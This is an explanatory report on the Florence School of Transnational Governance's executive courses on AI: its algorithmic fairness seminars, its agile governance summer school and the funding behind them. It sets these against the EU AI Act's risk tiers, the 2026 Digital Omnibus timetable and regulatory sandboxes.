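# The Florence School of Transnational Governance's executive courses on AI and digital governance

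## The school, its executive training and the EU law its students work under

The Florence School of Transnational Governance (STG) is the public policy school of the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence. It offers a master's degree, hosts fellows and runs short executive courses for officials, diplomats and other professionals whose work crosses borders. Since 2022, several of these courses have dealt with artificial intelligence. Three are publicly documented in enough detail to describe: a seminar on algorithmic fairness (the study of when automated decisions treat groups of people unequally, and how to correct this), a summer school on agile governance (policymaking that officials test and revise often), and an online course on AI and governance. They ran while the EU was negotiating, adopting and starting to apply its AI Act, the 2024 regulation that many participants would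 have to apply or obey.

### The institute and the school

The six founding members of the European Communities set up the EUI in 1972 as a research centre for the social sciences. It has the legal status of an international organisation. The EUI's *Executive Education 2025 Catalogue* (2025) lists the institute's parts: departments of law, economics, history and political science, the Robert Schuman Centre for Advanced Studies, and the STG.

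The STG opened in 2017. A high-level group under Mario Monti, the former Italian prime minister, set its initial direction, and the school later followed its own business plan (EUI, 2023). It is based in Palazzo Buontalenti in the centre of Florence, whose auditorium was once a courtroom of the city's court of appeal. In 2024-25 it had 11 full-time and 24 adjunct professors and took in 55 new master's students, according to the EUI's *Relive the 2024-2025 academic year in 10 steps*.

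The school listed digital policy among its subjects before it had a course on AI. An early brochure, the EUI's *Executive Education*, lists "Digital Governance & Data Policy" first among its themes. In 2023 the school chose five new full-time professors, including one for digital governance. It also houses a research Chair on AI and Democracy, which ran the fairness seminar.

### How the courses work

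The STG's executive courses are short and end in a certificate of attendance, not a degree. According to the early brochure, they last two to seven consecutive days and take place online, on campus or in a mix of the two.

Anyone may apply for an open-call course. A typical example is "High-Quality Regulation: Tools and Practice", which ran for four days in Florence in March 2025. Its teachers included Andrea Renda, a part-time professor at the school, and five civil servants from the Western Balkans attended through a programme of the Regional School of Public Administration (ReSPA, 2025). For a tailored programme, a single client, usually a public body, commissions the course and chooses who attends. The school has taught tailored courses on gender budgeting for the European Commission's budget department and on regulation to Romanian officials for the World Bank. Summer schools last a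 week and are held in person, normally in June or July. The EUI also sells study visits of one to three days.

Across the whole institute, 51% of teaching is residential, 42% is online, and the rest mixes the two. Some open-call courses count towards a joint certificate of the European and Transnational Governance Network (ETGN), a group of seven European institutions. Professionals who want a degree can take the EUI's two-year, part-time Global Executive Master.

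AI is a small part of the executive training. The 2025 catalogue lists about fifty courses, and only two have AI in the title: the online course on AI and governance, and the ETGN summer school. Energy regulation and banking take up far more of its pages. None of the tailored programmes described in the EUI's STG reports for 2022-23 and 2024-25 is about AI.

### How many people, and who they are

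The STG reported 35 trainings and 896 participants for 2022-23. Ten of the trainings were open-call, and seven of those had become annual.

The school held 41 training activities with 1,581 participants in 2024-25. The numbers appear apart from their labels in the report, but their order pairs 1,581 with "participants". The school also counted only 155 events of every kind between September 2024 and June 2025, so it cannot have held 1,581 trainings.

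Compared with 2022-23, the number of participants rose by 76% and the number of activities by only 17%, so the average group grew from about 26 people to about 39. Some of that growth may come from a change in which courses were counted. According to a note beside the newer figures, they include courses by STG Climate and by the European Digital Media Observatory, a counter-disinformation network at the school that offers free online modules. The older figures have no such note. Neither report breaks the participants down by course, so the totals don't show how many people studied AI.

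The EUI's 2025 catalogue breaks down participants by employer for the institute as a whole. Of these participants, 51% come from national public administrations, 22% from EU institutions, 9% from the private sector, 7% from academic institutions and 5% from international organisations. The rest come from civil society and a residual group. These shares cover all EUI courses for professionals, including those for bank supervisors, energy regulators and competition judges, so the mix in an STG course on AI may be quite different.

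### The programme for Western Balkan diplomats

The school's best-documented tailored programme trains junior and mid-career diplomats from Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs and International Cooperation has paid for it since 2022. Italy and the EUI want the region's officials to be ready for negotiations on joining the EU. By the time of the 2025 catalogue, the school had held four courses in Florence and two meetings for senior officials, in Ohrid and Podgorica. The 2023 course lasted two weeks, and another, with 16 diplomats, lasted ten days. About 65 officials had taken part by October 2024, according to the EUI's *The Western Balkans in the EU's Next Geopolitical Cycle* (2024).

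No public account of the programme mentions AI. The EUI lists its subjects as EU policymaking and diplomatic skills, and the Podgorica meeting covered European security, reform in the region and the future of enlargement. A related summer school in Budva in June 2025 covered enlargement, the Draghi and Letta reports on the EU economy, and how the Council presidency works, according to ReSPA's *Summer School on EU Policy, Enlargement and Reform*.

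The part of the programme closest to digital policy is a recurring session on foreign information manipulation, meaning organised attempts by other states to mislead a country's public. Trainers from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the EU's foreign-policy research agency, first gave it on 30 May 2023 (EUISS, *CFI project trains Western Balkans diplomats*, 2023). In June 2024 they returned to teach 18 diplomats methods for investigating such interference (EUISS, 2024). The June 2025 session included exercises on the "technical and strategic aspects" of resisting it (EUISS, 2025). That session probably covered synthetic images and automated accounts, but this is a guess from the title. The programme is part of the school's executive training, but it is not evidence that the school teaches AI.

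### The AI Act: tiers of risk

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets stricter duties for uses of AI that could do more harm. EU officials call this the risk-based approach. Most duties fall on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and some fall on deployers, who use one in their work. A ministry or city council can be a deployer. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if they place systems on the EU market, as the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

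The Act bans AI systems in its top risk category, such as those that manipulate people harmfully, exploit their vulnerabilities or score them unfairly in ways that threaten their rights.

High-risk systems are the next category below banned ones, and an AI system can qualify in two ways. The first is through its use in the sensitive fields covered by Annex III of the Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. The second is by serving as a safety component in a product that already needs a third-party safety check under the EU laws in Annex I, as many medical devices do. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation and pass a conformity assessment. Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental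 rights before they use a system.

A lighter tier of rules covers transparency. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need a visible label. Systems that generate content must also mark it in a way software can detect. For most other uses, such as spam filters, the Act adds no duties beyond the general one on AI literacy.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules because they have no single use to classify. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). More detailed guidance comes from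 codes of practice, which are soft law that companies sign voluntarily, while the Act itself is hard law, enforced with fines.

### Who enforces it

EU and national authorities divide enforcement between them. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises those that EU institutions use. An official in a national ministry will therefore deal mainly with a national authority, even when the official's AI tool runs on an American model.

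The obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The same maximum fines apply to companies that break the transparency rules. EU institutions face fines of at most €750,000, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

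### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The Act was taking effect in stages when the EU changed the schedule through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI". The regulation dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. The dates below come from the regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

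| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans, definitions and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; end of a grace period for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each Member State to have a regulatory sandbox |
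| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The largest change is the delay to the high-risk rules, by sixteen months for Annex III and a year for Annex I. Legislators delayed them because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to check compliance. The school's earliest teaching on AI came before the Act was law, and even in December 2026 the tier that matters most to public administrations is still a year away from applying. Anyone who learned the original dates in a 2024 or 2025 course now has the wrong ones.

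The Omnibus also adds two bans, one on AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent and one on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. It simplifies paperwork for smaller companies and gives the AI Office the power to inspect premises and to impose daily penalties on operators of the systems it supervises. The office may also run an EU-level regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision.

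Checking whether an AI system treats ethnic groups differently requires data on who belongs to which group, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed sensitive data to detect and correct bias. An amendment adds Article 4a, which extends this exception to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. The article permits bias checks but does not require them. An organisation may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. It may not share the sensitive data with outside parties, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. The legislators give the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences.

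### The duty on AI literacy

Article 4 is the part of the Act most directly relevant to a school that sells training. From February 2025 it required providers and deployers of AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for the work they did with it. Companies, especially smaller ones, complained of the burden. A draft in the Council of the EU would have shifted the duty to the Member States and the Commission.

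The final text of the Omnibus leaves the AI literacy duty in Article 4 with employers but weakens it. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff, taking into account what staff already know and where they will use the system, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The Commission and the Member States must help, and the legislators mention training opportunities as one way to do so. A ministry that uses AI thus has a legal reason to train its officials, and governments have a reason to pay for courses. But Article 4 prescribes no syllabus, examination or certificate. A certificate of attendance from Florence can help an employer show that it took a measure, but does not prove that the official can judge an AI system.

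## The seminar on algorithmic fairness, 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 and October 2024, the STG held a three-day seminar in Florence on bias in AI systems. The school's Chair on AI and Democracy, a small research group under the Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity, organised it. Innerarity led both editions with Ruth Rubio-Marín, a constitutional lawyer who teaches part-time at the school. They wanted participants from public bodies, companies and civil society who were using algorithmic systems or were about to, and officials who draft or evaluate regulation.

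### Bias and fairness in a hiring decision

A biased system makes errors that fall more heavily on one group than on another. These errors often come from its training data. A hiring tool trained on a company's past decisions will tend to copy the preferences of the managers who made them. Fairness is harder to define because there are several reasonable standards, and an organisation often cannot meet all of them at once. The following example uses made-up numbers and is not course material.

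Suppose an employer has 80 posts and 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Fifty applicants from group A and 30 from group B are qualified, and the employer's AI tool identifies them perfectly. If the employer hires all 80, no qualified applicant is rejected, but 50% of group A get a job and only 30% of group B do.

Now suppose the employer wants equal selection rates and hires 40 people from each group. It rejects 10 qualified applicants from group A. In group B, it hires all 30 qualified applicants and 10 unqualified ones. A qualified applicant's chance of being hired is now 80% in group A and 100% in group B.

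The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. A group's selection rate is

s = pq + (1 − p)u

where p is the share of the group that is qualified, q is a qualified applicant's chance of getting the job and u is an unqualified applicant's chance. If q and u are the same for both groups, and q is larger than u, the selection rates must differ whenever p differs. The employer could make both s and q equal by hiring 24 qualified and 16 unqualified people from group B. But that means rejecting six qualified people from group B in favour of six unqualified people from the same group, which is hard to defend to anyone.

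The better standard depends partly on why p differs. If "qualified" only reflects the ratings of prejudiced managers, the figure of 30 is biased, and equal selection rates may be closer to fair. If the measure is sound, the ten rejected applicants from group A have good reason to complain. If A and B are ethnic groups, the employer may need to rely on the AI Act's exception for sensitive data to check any of these rates.

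### The 2023 edition

The first edition ran from 16 to 18 October 2023 at the Badia Fiesolana, on the campus of the European University Institute (EUI). The timetable below comes from the EUI's *AI & Biases* (2023).

| Session | Speaker | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome, introductions and overview | Rubio-Marín, Innerarity | 1.5 |
| Biases and AI: the European perspective | Lina Gálvez Muñoz | 1.5 |
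| Foundations of Ethical Artificial Intelligence | Emilia Gómez | 3 |
| Algorithms and personnel selection | Tomás Chamorro-Premuzic | 1.5 |
| Facial recognition technologies in societies | Stefania Milan | 1.5 |
| Policymaking with and for AI: Key challenges | Andrea Renda | 3 |
| Current practices for algorithmic fairness in the private sector | Pilar Manchón Portillo | 1.5 |
| Exercise: the way towards a fairer and more inclusive AI | None named | 1.5 |
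| Feedback, evaluations and certificates | None named | 1 |

Gálvez gave the only teaching session on the first afternoon. The agenda does not list her post, but she was a Spanish Socialist member of the European Parliament, which was then negotiating the AI Act with the member states' governments.

Gómez had the whole second morning. She was a senior researcher at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The European University Institute lists her on the Chair's advisory board.

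Chamorro-Premuzic, an organisational psychologist, covered hiring, the subject of the earlier example. He was a professor at University College London and Columbia University and chief innovation officer at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. His job there gave him direct knowledge of recruitment, but also a commercial interest in employers' trust in selection software. On the seminar's first day he also gave a public lecture at the school. The European University Institute's announcement, *How biased is AI and what can we do about it?* (2023), describes it as a talk on how AI can help organisations predict performance while preserving fairness. The lecture began at five o'clock in another building, half an hour before Gálvez's session ended, so participants could not attend both in full.

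Milan, a research fellow at the school and a member of the Chair's team, spoke next, on facial recognition. Bias can arise there because the software misidentifies members of one group more often, or because the police point their cameras at some neighbourhoods more than others. The words "in societies" in her title suggest that she discussed where the police point their cameras at least as much as the software's errors.

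Renda, a professor at the school, taught on the third morning. "With and for AI" probably referred to governments' use of AI and their regulation of it. In the afternoon Manchón, senior director of engineering for AI research strategy at Google, spoke about company practice. She was the only speaker from a company that builds large AI models, and her employer also had a stake in the subject. The closing exercise has no named leader. Marta Cantero Gamito, a research fellow with the Chair, may have run it, since she is listed as an instructor but has no session of her own.

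The organisers advertised about 22 hours of training, not counting lunches and coffee breaks. The sessions added up to 16 hours, or 13.5 without the welcome and the feedback. The three days lasted 21.5 hours from the first lunch to the final farewell, excluding dinner, so the advertised figure probably included the breaks. The two sessions closest to EU policy, those of Gálvez and Renda, took 4.5 hours, a third of the 13.5 hours of teaching.

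The seminar was meant to teach participants to identify and reduce bias in their own organisations. The organisers promised case studies, role-play and project work, but only one session on the agenda is marked as an exercise. Some of the other speakers may have included exercises in their lectures. The seminar's 13.5 hours gave participants enough time to learn what to ask a software supplier, but probably not how to repair a model.

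### The 2024 edition

The second edition, from 9 to 11 October 2024, had a new title and mostly new instructors. According to the European University Institute's *Algorithmic Fairness in AI*, the seminar lasted about 15 hours, a much more realistic figure for a three-day course. Only Renda and Cantero Gamito returned. They were joined by the legal scholars Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia, both part-time professors in the EUI's law department, and Roberta Calegari, an assistant professor at the University of Bologna's institute for human-centred AI. The list of instructors included nobody from a company or the European Commission.

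There is no public timetable for 2024, so who taught what can only be inferred. Calegari probably taught the technical part. Nine days after the seminar, she chaired a workshop session of research papers, including one on combining fairness with causal graphs (AEQUITAS, *Workshop Program*, 2024). Sartor and Lagioia are the most likely to have taught discrimination law.

The organisers now built the course around three subjects: ethics, technology and regulation. Participants would start with approaches to discrimination and fairness, then learn how AI works and how bias gets into it, and finish with the European perspective and "the main challenges of the current and future regulatory mechanisms".

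According to the 2023 overview, the course opened with a European perspective on AI's effects on society, to set the scene. The overview did not mention regulation in describing this part. The other two days were about practice in government, industry and civil society. In 2024, the European part moved to the end and the overview listed regulation as a subject.

The AI Act entered into force ten weeks before the second edition, but neither description mentions it, so it's unclear whether the Act prompted the new wording. Data protection and equality law were also "current" in 2023, and the arrival of two law professors would be enough to explain the added text about law. The teaching may have changed less than the description, since Renda had already spent three hours on policymaking in 2023 and the list of what participants would learn is identical in both years.

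### Who paid for it

Participants in 2024 paid no fee because the Chair covered the cost. The EUI provided lunches and coffee, and participants paid for their own travel and rooms. The 2023 programme lists no fee.

Three bodies founded the Chair, with money from Spain, in an agreement signed on 31 May 2021: the Spanish government's department for digitalisation and AI, the EUI, and the Institute of Democratic Governance, a research centre in San Sebastián that Innerarity directs. The text is in *Resolución de 7 de junio de 2021* (2021), a notice in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado. The agreement left the choice of the Chair's holder to the EUI, under the EUI's usual procedure for part-time professors.

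In October 2021 the Spanish government granted the EUI €1,395,000 of EU recovery money for four academic years, 2021-22 to 2024-25. The yearly budget of €348,750, set out in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 857/2021, de 5 de octubre* (2021), was as follows:

| Purpose | Euros per year |
|---|---|
| Senior professor | 90,000 |
| Two postdoctoral researchers | 90,000 |
| Conferences, training, visiting experts and similar | 75,000 |
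| Support and logistics | 69,750 |
| Part-time secretary | 24,000 |

The €75,000 line presumably paid for the seminar. The government awarded the grant without a competition, on the grounds that only the EUI could do the work. It funded the work partly because new laws on AI could create demand for people who understood the subject, and the seminar was meant to train such people.

The decree also bars the EUI from combining the grant with other income for the same purpose. Charging participants or their ministries might have broken that rule, which may be a second reason the seminar was free.

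### The Chair's other training

Most of the Chair's other teaching was shorter or for a different audience. In October 2022 it launched REDemocracIA, an Ibero-American network that held online discussions every two months. Their subjects included bias, the use of AI in courts and the protection of "neuro-rights", according to the European University Institute (EUI). A session in December 2022 covered regulatory sandboxes, and its speakers included people from Harvard and the Spanish government, according to the EUI's *Activities & Events* (2023). Innerarity's group also ran a seminar in the school's master's programme, according to the EUI's *Artificial intelligence and democratic ethic*.

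In July 2025 Innerarity and Cantero Gamito directed a two-day summer course in San Sebastián for the general public. Participants could come in person or watch online, and needed no technical knowledge. They took part in a simulation of decisions based on AI-generated data, and worked in groups on principles for democratic AI. The standard price was €87, or €25 for young people who registered early, according to UIK's *Desafíos democráticos de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025).

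### Innerarity on AI and democracy

Innerarity's own interest is broader than bias. He explained his view in *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, a Universitat Oberta de Catalunya interview by Ana Sofía Cardenal, a professor in its law and political science faculty.

He accepts that governments will use algorithms more and more, and wants to set conditions on their use. He rejects a "democracy of recommendations", in which a government would infer what citizens want from their digital traces, as Amazon infers what a customer might buy. In his view, what people want politically is what they say they want, and a system that guesses it from their behaviour treats citizens as consumers.

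His second worry is opacity. A citizen can ask an official for reasons, but it would be hard to get any from a machine. He cites a Dutch case in which an algorithm treated mistakes by migrants with poor Dutch as benefit fraud. That is bias in the seminar's sense, but Innerarity doesn't think adding ethics to a finished system is enough to prevent it. In a 2026 conference abstract, printed in SIPEIA's *Book of Abstracts*, he argues that for AI to be democratic "people should be present along its life cycle". This is slightly at odds with the seminar, much of which was about helping organisations find and reduce bias in systems they already had.

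Innerarity warns that algorithms may erode people's ability to form their own opinions. Cardenal objected that people raised the same fear about radio and television, that opinions have always been open to influence, and that the fully independent citizen may never have existed. Innerarity did not really answer this, and talked instead about "digital hysteria", the mix of inflated hope and panic that he thinks surrounds the technology. When she asked whether democratic deliberation was a fiction too, he agreed that it was, but defended it as a check on simply adding up people's interests. Her objection seems to me a good one, but it does not weaken his case against inferred preferences.

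His claim that machines lack common sense and need everything spelled out holds up less well now, because current language models routinely interpret vague requests correctly. But his political argument doesn't depend on that claim, since correctly predicting what citizens want is still not the same as consulting them.

### After 2025

The grant ran until the end of August 2025. On 29 July the Spanish government amended its terms, citing the need for continuity and the risk that work in progress would remain unfinished. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 688/2025, de 29 de julio* (2025) adds no money and keeps 2024-25 as the last funded year, but it allows the project to be extended if the EUI requests this a month before the end date. If the end date was 31 August, the deadline for the request fell on the day the amendment took effect.

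The founding agreement ran for four years from September 2021. The three parties could extend it by up to four more years if all agreed, but it is unclear whether they did. The EUI was also to draw up a ten-year plan for keeping the Chair going.

The Chair survived at least in name. The University of Macerata's *AI and Democracy* (2026), a poster for a talk on 4 February 2026, still lists Innerarity as holder of the Chair at the STG. The poster is weak evidence about the Chair's budget or staff, because a professor can keep a title after the funding ends.

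The European University Institute's 2025 catalogue does not list the seminar under either of its titles. The institute's *Highlights* page about the Chair, last updated in March 2025, announces an "upcoming" three-day training with the 2024 description. But it also lists a lecture from that January as upcoming, so the training notice was probably left over from the second edition.

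## The summer school on agile governance, 2022 to 2025

Andrea Renda, an instructor in both editions of the fairness seminar, also helped lead a four-day summer school on agile governance, held in Florence every summer from 2022 to 2025. The STG hosted it for the European and Transnational Governance Network (ETGN), and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) cooperated on the first edition. The course also covered foresight, crisis leadership and citizen participation, and spent less time on AI than its later title suggests.

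### What agile governance means

The Florence School of Transnational Governance's *ETGN Summer School on Agile Governance* describes agile governance as "adaptive, human-centered, inclusive, multi-stakeholder and sustainable policymaking". The distinctive word is "adaptive", since most of the others name virtues that few officials would reject. For example, a city that wants delivery robots on its pavements could allow twenty robots in one district for six months, count the accidents and complaints, and then decide on the rules and a date for reviewing them, rather than writing permanent rules at once.

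The idea of agile governance came from software companies, which began to release products in small pieces and correct them once customers had used them. Managers applied this method to other work, and governments then took up the idea. The course description cites initiatives since 2020 by the Japanese government and by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. It also cites the "Agile Nations" agreement, which Canada, Denmark, Italy, Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed at a panel organised by the OECD and the World Economic Forum. The agreement is evidence that the vocabulary has spread, but not that these governments now make rules differently.

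### The four editions

The figures below for 2022 and 2023 come from the EUI School of Transnational Governance's *ETGN Summer School on Agile Governance* (2022) and *ETGN Summer School on Agile Governance 2023* (2023). These figures exclude breaks, a tour, daily summaries and the closing ceremony.

| Dates | AI in the title? | Sessions on AI | Time on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 July 2022 | No | AI ethics; using AI and big data (two sessions) | 4.5 of 21 hours |
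| 19–22 June 2023 | No | Using AI and big data (two sessions) | 2.5 of 20 hours |
| 1–4 July 2024 | Yes | Using AI and big data | One morning |
| 8–11 July 2025 | Yes | Using AI and big data | Probably one morning |

The organisers added AI to the summer school's title in 2024, four weeks before the AI Act entered into force. The Florence School of Transnational Governance's *ETGN Summer School on Agile Governance* (2024) gives the new subtitle as "AI, Leadership and Strategic Foresight". But participants seem to have had more teaching on AI in 2022, when AI wasn't in the title. After 2022, the organisers dropped the session on ethics, taught by Alessandra Santacroce of the IBM Italia Foundation, and cut each remaining session from 90 minutes to 75. The timetable in the EUI's *Summer School on Agile Governance* (2025) again has only one item with AI in its name.

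A broader count would include related sessions, such as a European Commission official's 75-minute session in 2023 on the Big Data Test Infrastructure, a service on which public bodies can try out data analysis, and an afternoon in 2024 on "GovTech" (technology for government). Even so, the course was mainly about running governments. The 2023 speakers included an engineer from the European Space Agency, an Italian official on his country's scheme for testing innovations, and the head of experimental design at a government innovation centre in the United Arab Emirates. The AI Act does not appear in any session title from any year.

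There is no public sign of a fifth edition in 2026. The EUI lists the 2025 course as ended and gives no date for another. Other courses at the school covered parts of the same subject. A course in April and May 2026 covered agility and horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change, according to ReSPA's *Strategic Foresight*. The school's March 2026 course on regulation included sessions on AI, according to ReSPA's *High Quality Regulation*.

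### The day on AI and big data

The third day was about how governments could use AI, especially for prediction. A predictive model learns from past cases which features tend to go with an outcome, then estimates how likely that outcome is in a new case. A tax office might use one to choose whom to audit, or a city to decide which restaurants to inspect first. Prediction is useful to an agile government because the government can react to a pattern before it appears in the annual statistics.

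An invented example shows the main risk. Suppose 10,000 people each claim a benefit and 100 of the claims are fraudulent. A model flags 90 of the fraudulent claims, but also 495 (5%) of the 9,900 honest ones. About 85% of the 585 flagged claims are therefore honest. Although the model sounds accurate, officials who stopped every flagged payment would deny the benefit to 495 honest people.

Officials may also never find out which frauds the model missed. If they investigate only flagged claims, the ten undetected frauds go into the records as honest claims, and the next model is trained on those records.

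The organisers promised a discussion of "possible measures to promote the trustworthy use" of AI, but didn't name the measures publicly. In the benefit example, sensible measures would be to check a random sample of unflagged claims, have a caseworker review each flag before any payment stops, and tell claimants how to appeal. All three take staff time, which is often what the ministry hoped to save. The 2022 description also promised discussions with data scientists, but the outline for that day lists only Renda and Santacroce as speakers.

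### How a regulatory sandbox works

The course listed regulatory sandboxes among its tools every year. The first sandbox was a British scheme for financial technology in 2016, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). The AI Act brought the method into EU law on AI. The steps below follow the amended Article 57, as it appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI*, for a company building software to rank job applicants.

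1. The company applies to the national authority. Taking part is voluntary.
2. The company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which covers the aims, methods, conditions and length of the test.
3. The company develops and tests its software while the authority advises it on the risks and on what the Act requires. The plan may include tests in real conditions, for example with actual applicants at a willing employer.
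4. If a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights appears, the company must reduce it. If it can't, the authority may suspend or end the test, and must inform the AI Office.
5. The authority writes an exit report on the results. The company can use this report in its conformity assessment, and the assessors must take it "positively into account", but it does not guarantee that the software will pass.

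If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act, but it must still pay for any damage it does to others.

Each member state must have at least one AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act first required. It can set one up alone or with other countries, or join an existing one that gives it equivalent coverage.

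Most governments were far from ready for the original date. In August 2025 the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern counted one working sandbox, in Spain. Five countries were building theirs, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. These figures cover 26 of the 27 states. In May 2026 there was still only one in operation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The Spanish sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 the authority that runs it published compliance guidelines drawing on the experience. Sandboxes are meant to produce this kind of guidance, which companies that never took part can also use.

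Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies three difficulties: national authorities' capacity, coordination between them, and companies' willingness to take part. Uneven resources could make the coordination problem worse. Marcelin warns that companies may choose the least strict sandbox. The Commission must adopt common rules to prevent this kind of fragmentation, but they were still a draft when the EU's data protection supervisor commented on them in March (EDPS, 2026).

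On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed common principles for regulatory sandboxes in every field. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on the principles in early December. They cover who may take part, who is liable, how to stop a harmful test and how to share results, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The text is a recommendation and is not legally binding. A government that has not started on its AI sandbox still has to find the staff and money.

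### Can a binding law be agile?

Two of the summer school's teachers work on this question professionally. Renda coordinated the 2023 edition with George Papaconstantinou, a former Greek finance minister, and was scientific coordinator in 2024. At the time of the first edition, he headed the unit for regulation and the digital economy at CEPS, a Brussels think tank. He taught all the sessions on using AI in 2022 and 2023, but their titles concern governments' use of AI and give little indication of his view of the Act.

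Hiroki Habuka, a research professor at Kyoto University's law school, taught in all four editions. In 2023 he taught a full morning on designing agile governance systems, as much time as Renda had for AI. He advises the Japanese government and runs the company Smart Governance, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiroki Habuka*. He also consults for large companies on governance, so he has a commercial interest in an approach that leaves much of the work to them.

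Japan prefers sector-specific rules and general, voluntary guidelines for companies. In the lecture slides *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*, Habuka (2024) attributed this preference to a severe shortage of workers, a culture friendly to AI and the lack of a strong reason to regulate it. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, but it sets out principles and national policy rather than detailed duties for companies (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*). In *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, Habuka (2025) presents the country's position as consistent and stable.

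He had sounded less sure of that earlier in the year. In February, Habuka's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (2025) said that a government study group had set out "a very different vision" from two official reports of 2024. In March he said that policy had not changed dramatically since around 2016, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025). Both statements can be true if the 2024 reports were a brief departure, but a company that had planned around those reports would have had trouble telling how much policy had changed.

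The Japanese approach makes the AI Act look rigid. EU legislators wrote the risk categories and dates into a regulation, and needed another regulation to move the dates. A ministry can rewrite a guideline much faster. But a guideline gives little help to someone rejected by a biased hiring tool, unless another law covers the case. Hard law also helps companies, because a competitor can't gain by ignoring it.

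The Act also leaves room for revision. *Testbed Europe* (2026), a post on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, describes it as a structure for continuing experiment. One official aim of the sandboxes is "evidence-based regulatory learning", and national authorities must report each year on what they have learned, including, where relevant, possible changes to the Act. The post treats this partly as a drawback because it makes the law less stable and raises the question of who bears the uncertainty. When hiring software is tested, for example, applicants bear some of that uncertainty.

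The 2026 amendments are limited evidence that the Act can adapt. They were quick for EU legislation, coming into force eight months after the Commission proposed them in November 2025. But the legislators were responding to late preparations, and could not have learned much from sandboxes when only one was running. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) dismisses the changes as "more cosmetic than real". That is unfair as a description of the two new bans, but reasonable for the high-risk duties, which legislators mostly postponed.

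Agile methods therefore suit some parts of the Act much better than others. Authorities can easily test and revise guidance, and sandboxes give them a way to do so. Bans and duties backed by large fines need to stay predictable, or companies will wait for the next delay instead of complying. Evidence from the sandboxes will come slowly. An authority's first annual report is due a year after its sandbox opens, so a country that opens its sandbox right at the deadline will report in August 2028.

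### Participants, prices and the satisfaction score

The organisers invited policymakers, civil servants, lawyers, consultants and researchers, as well as staff of companies that deliver public services or build technology for government. The first edition had 26 participants of 13 nationalities, according to the ETGN's *Summer School Opportunities for Partnership*.

The full fee in 2025 was €2,000 for about 20 hours, including lunches and social events. Early registration reduced it to €1,800. National civil servants, EU officials, staff of NGOs and international organisations, and people in groups of more than three paid €1,700, so most of the public officials the course was meant for qualified for this price. Alumni and people working towards the ETGN's joint certificate paid €1,600. In 2022, a fee of €1,800 included a hotel, which the 2025 fee did not cover.

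Professionals earn the joint certificate by completing three courses at three different ETGN members within two years. The certificate carries no academic credits of its own, according to the College of Europe's *European and Transnational Governance Network*. The network had seven members when the summer school began and now has six, because Central European University is no longer a member.

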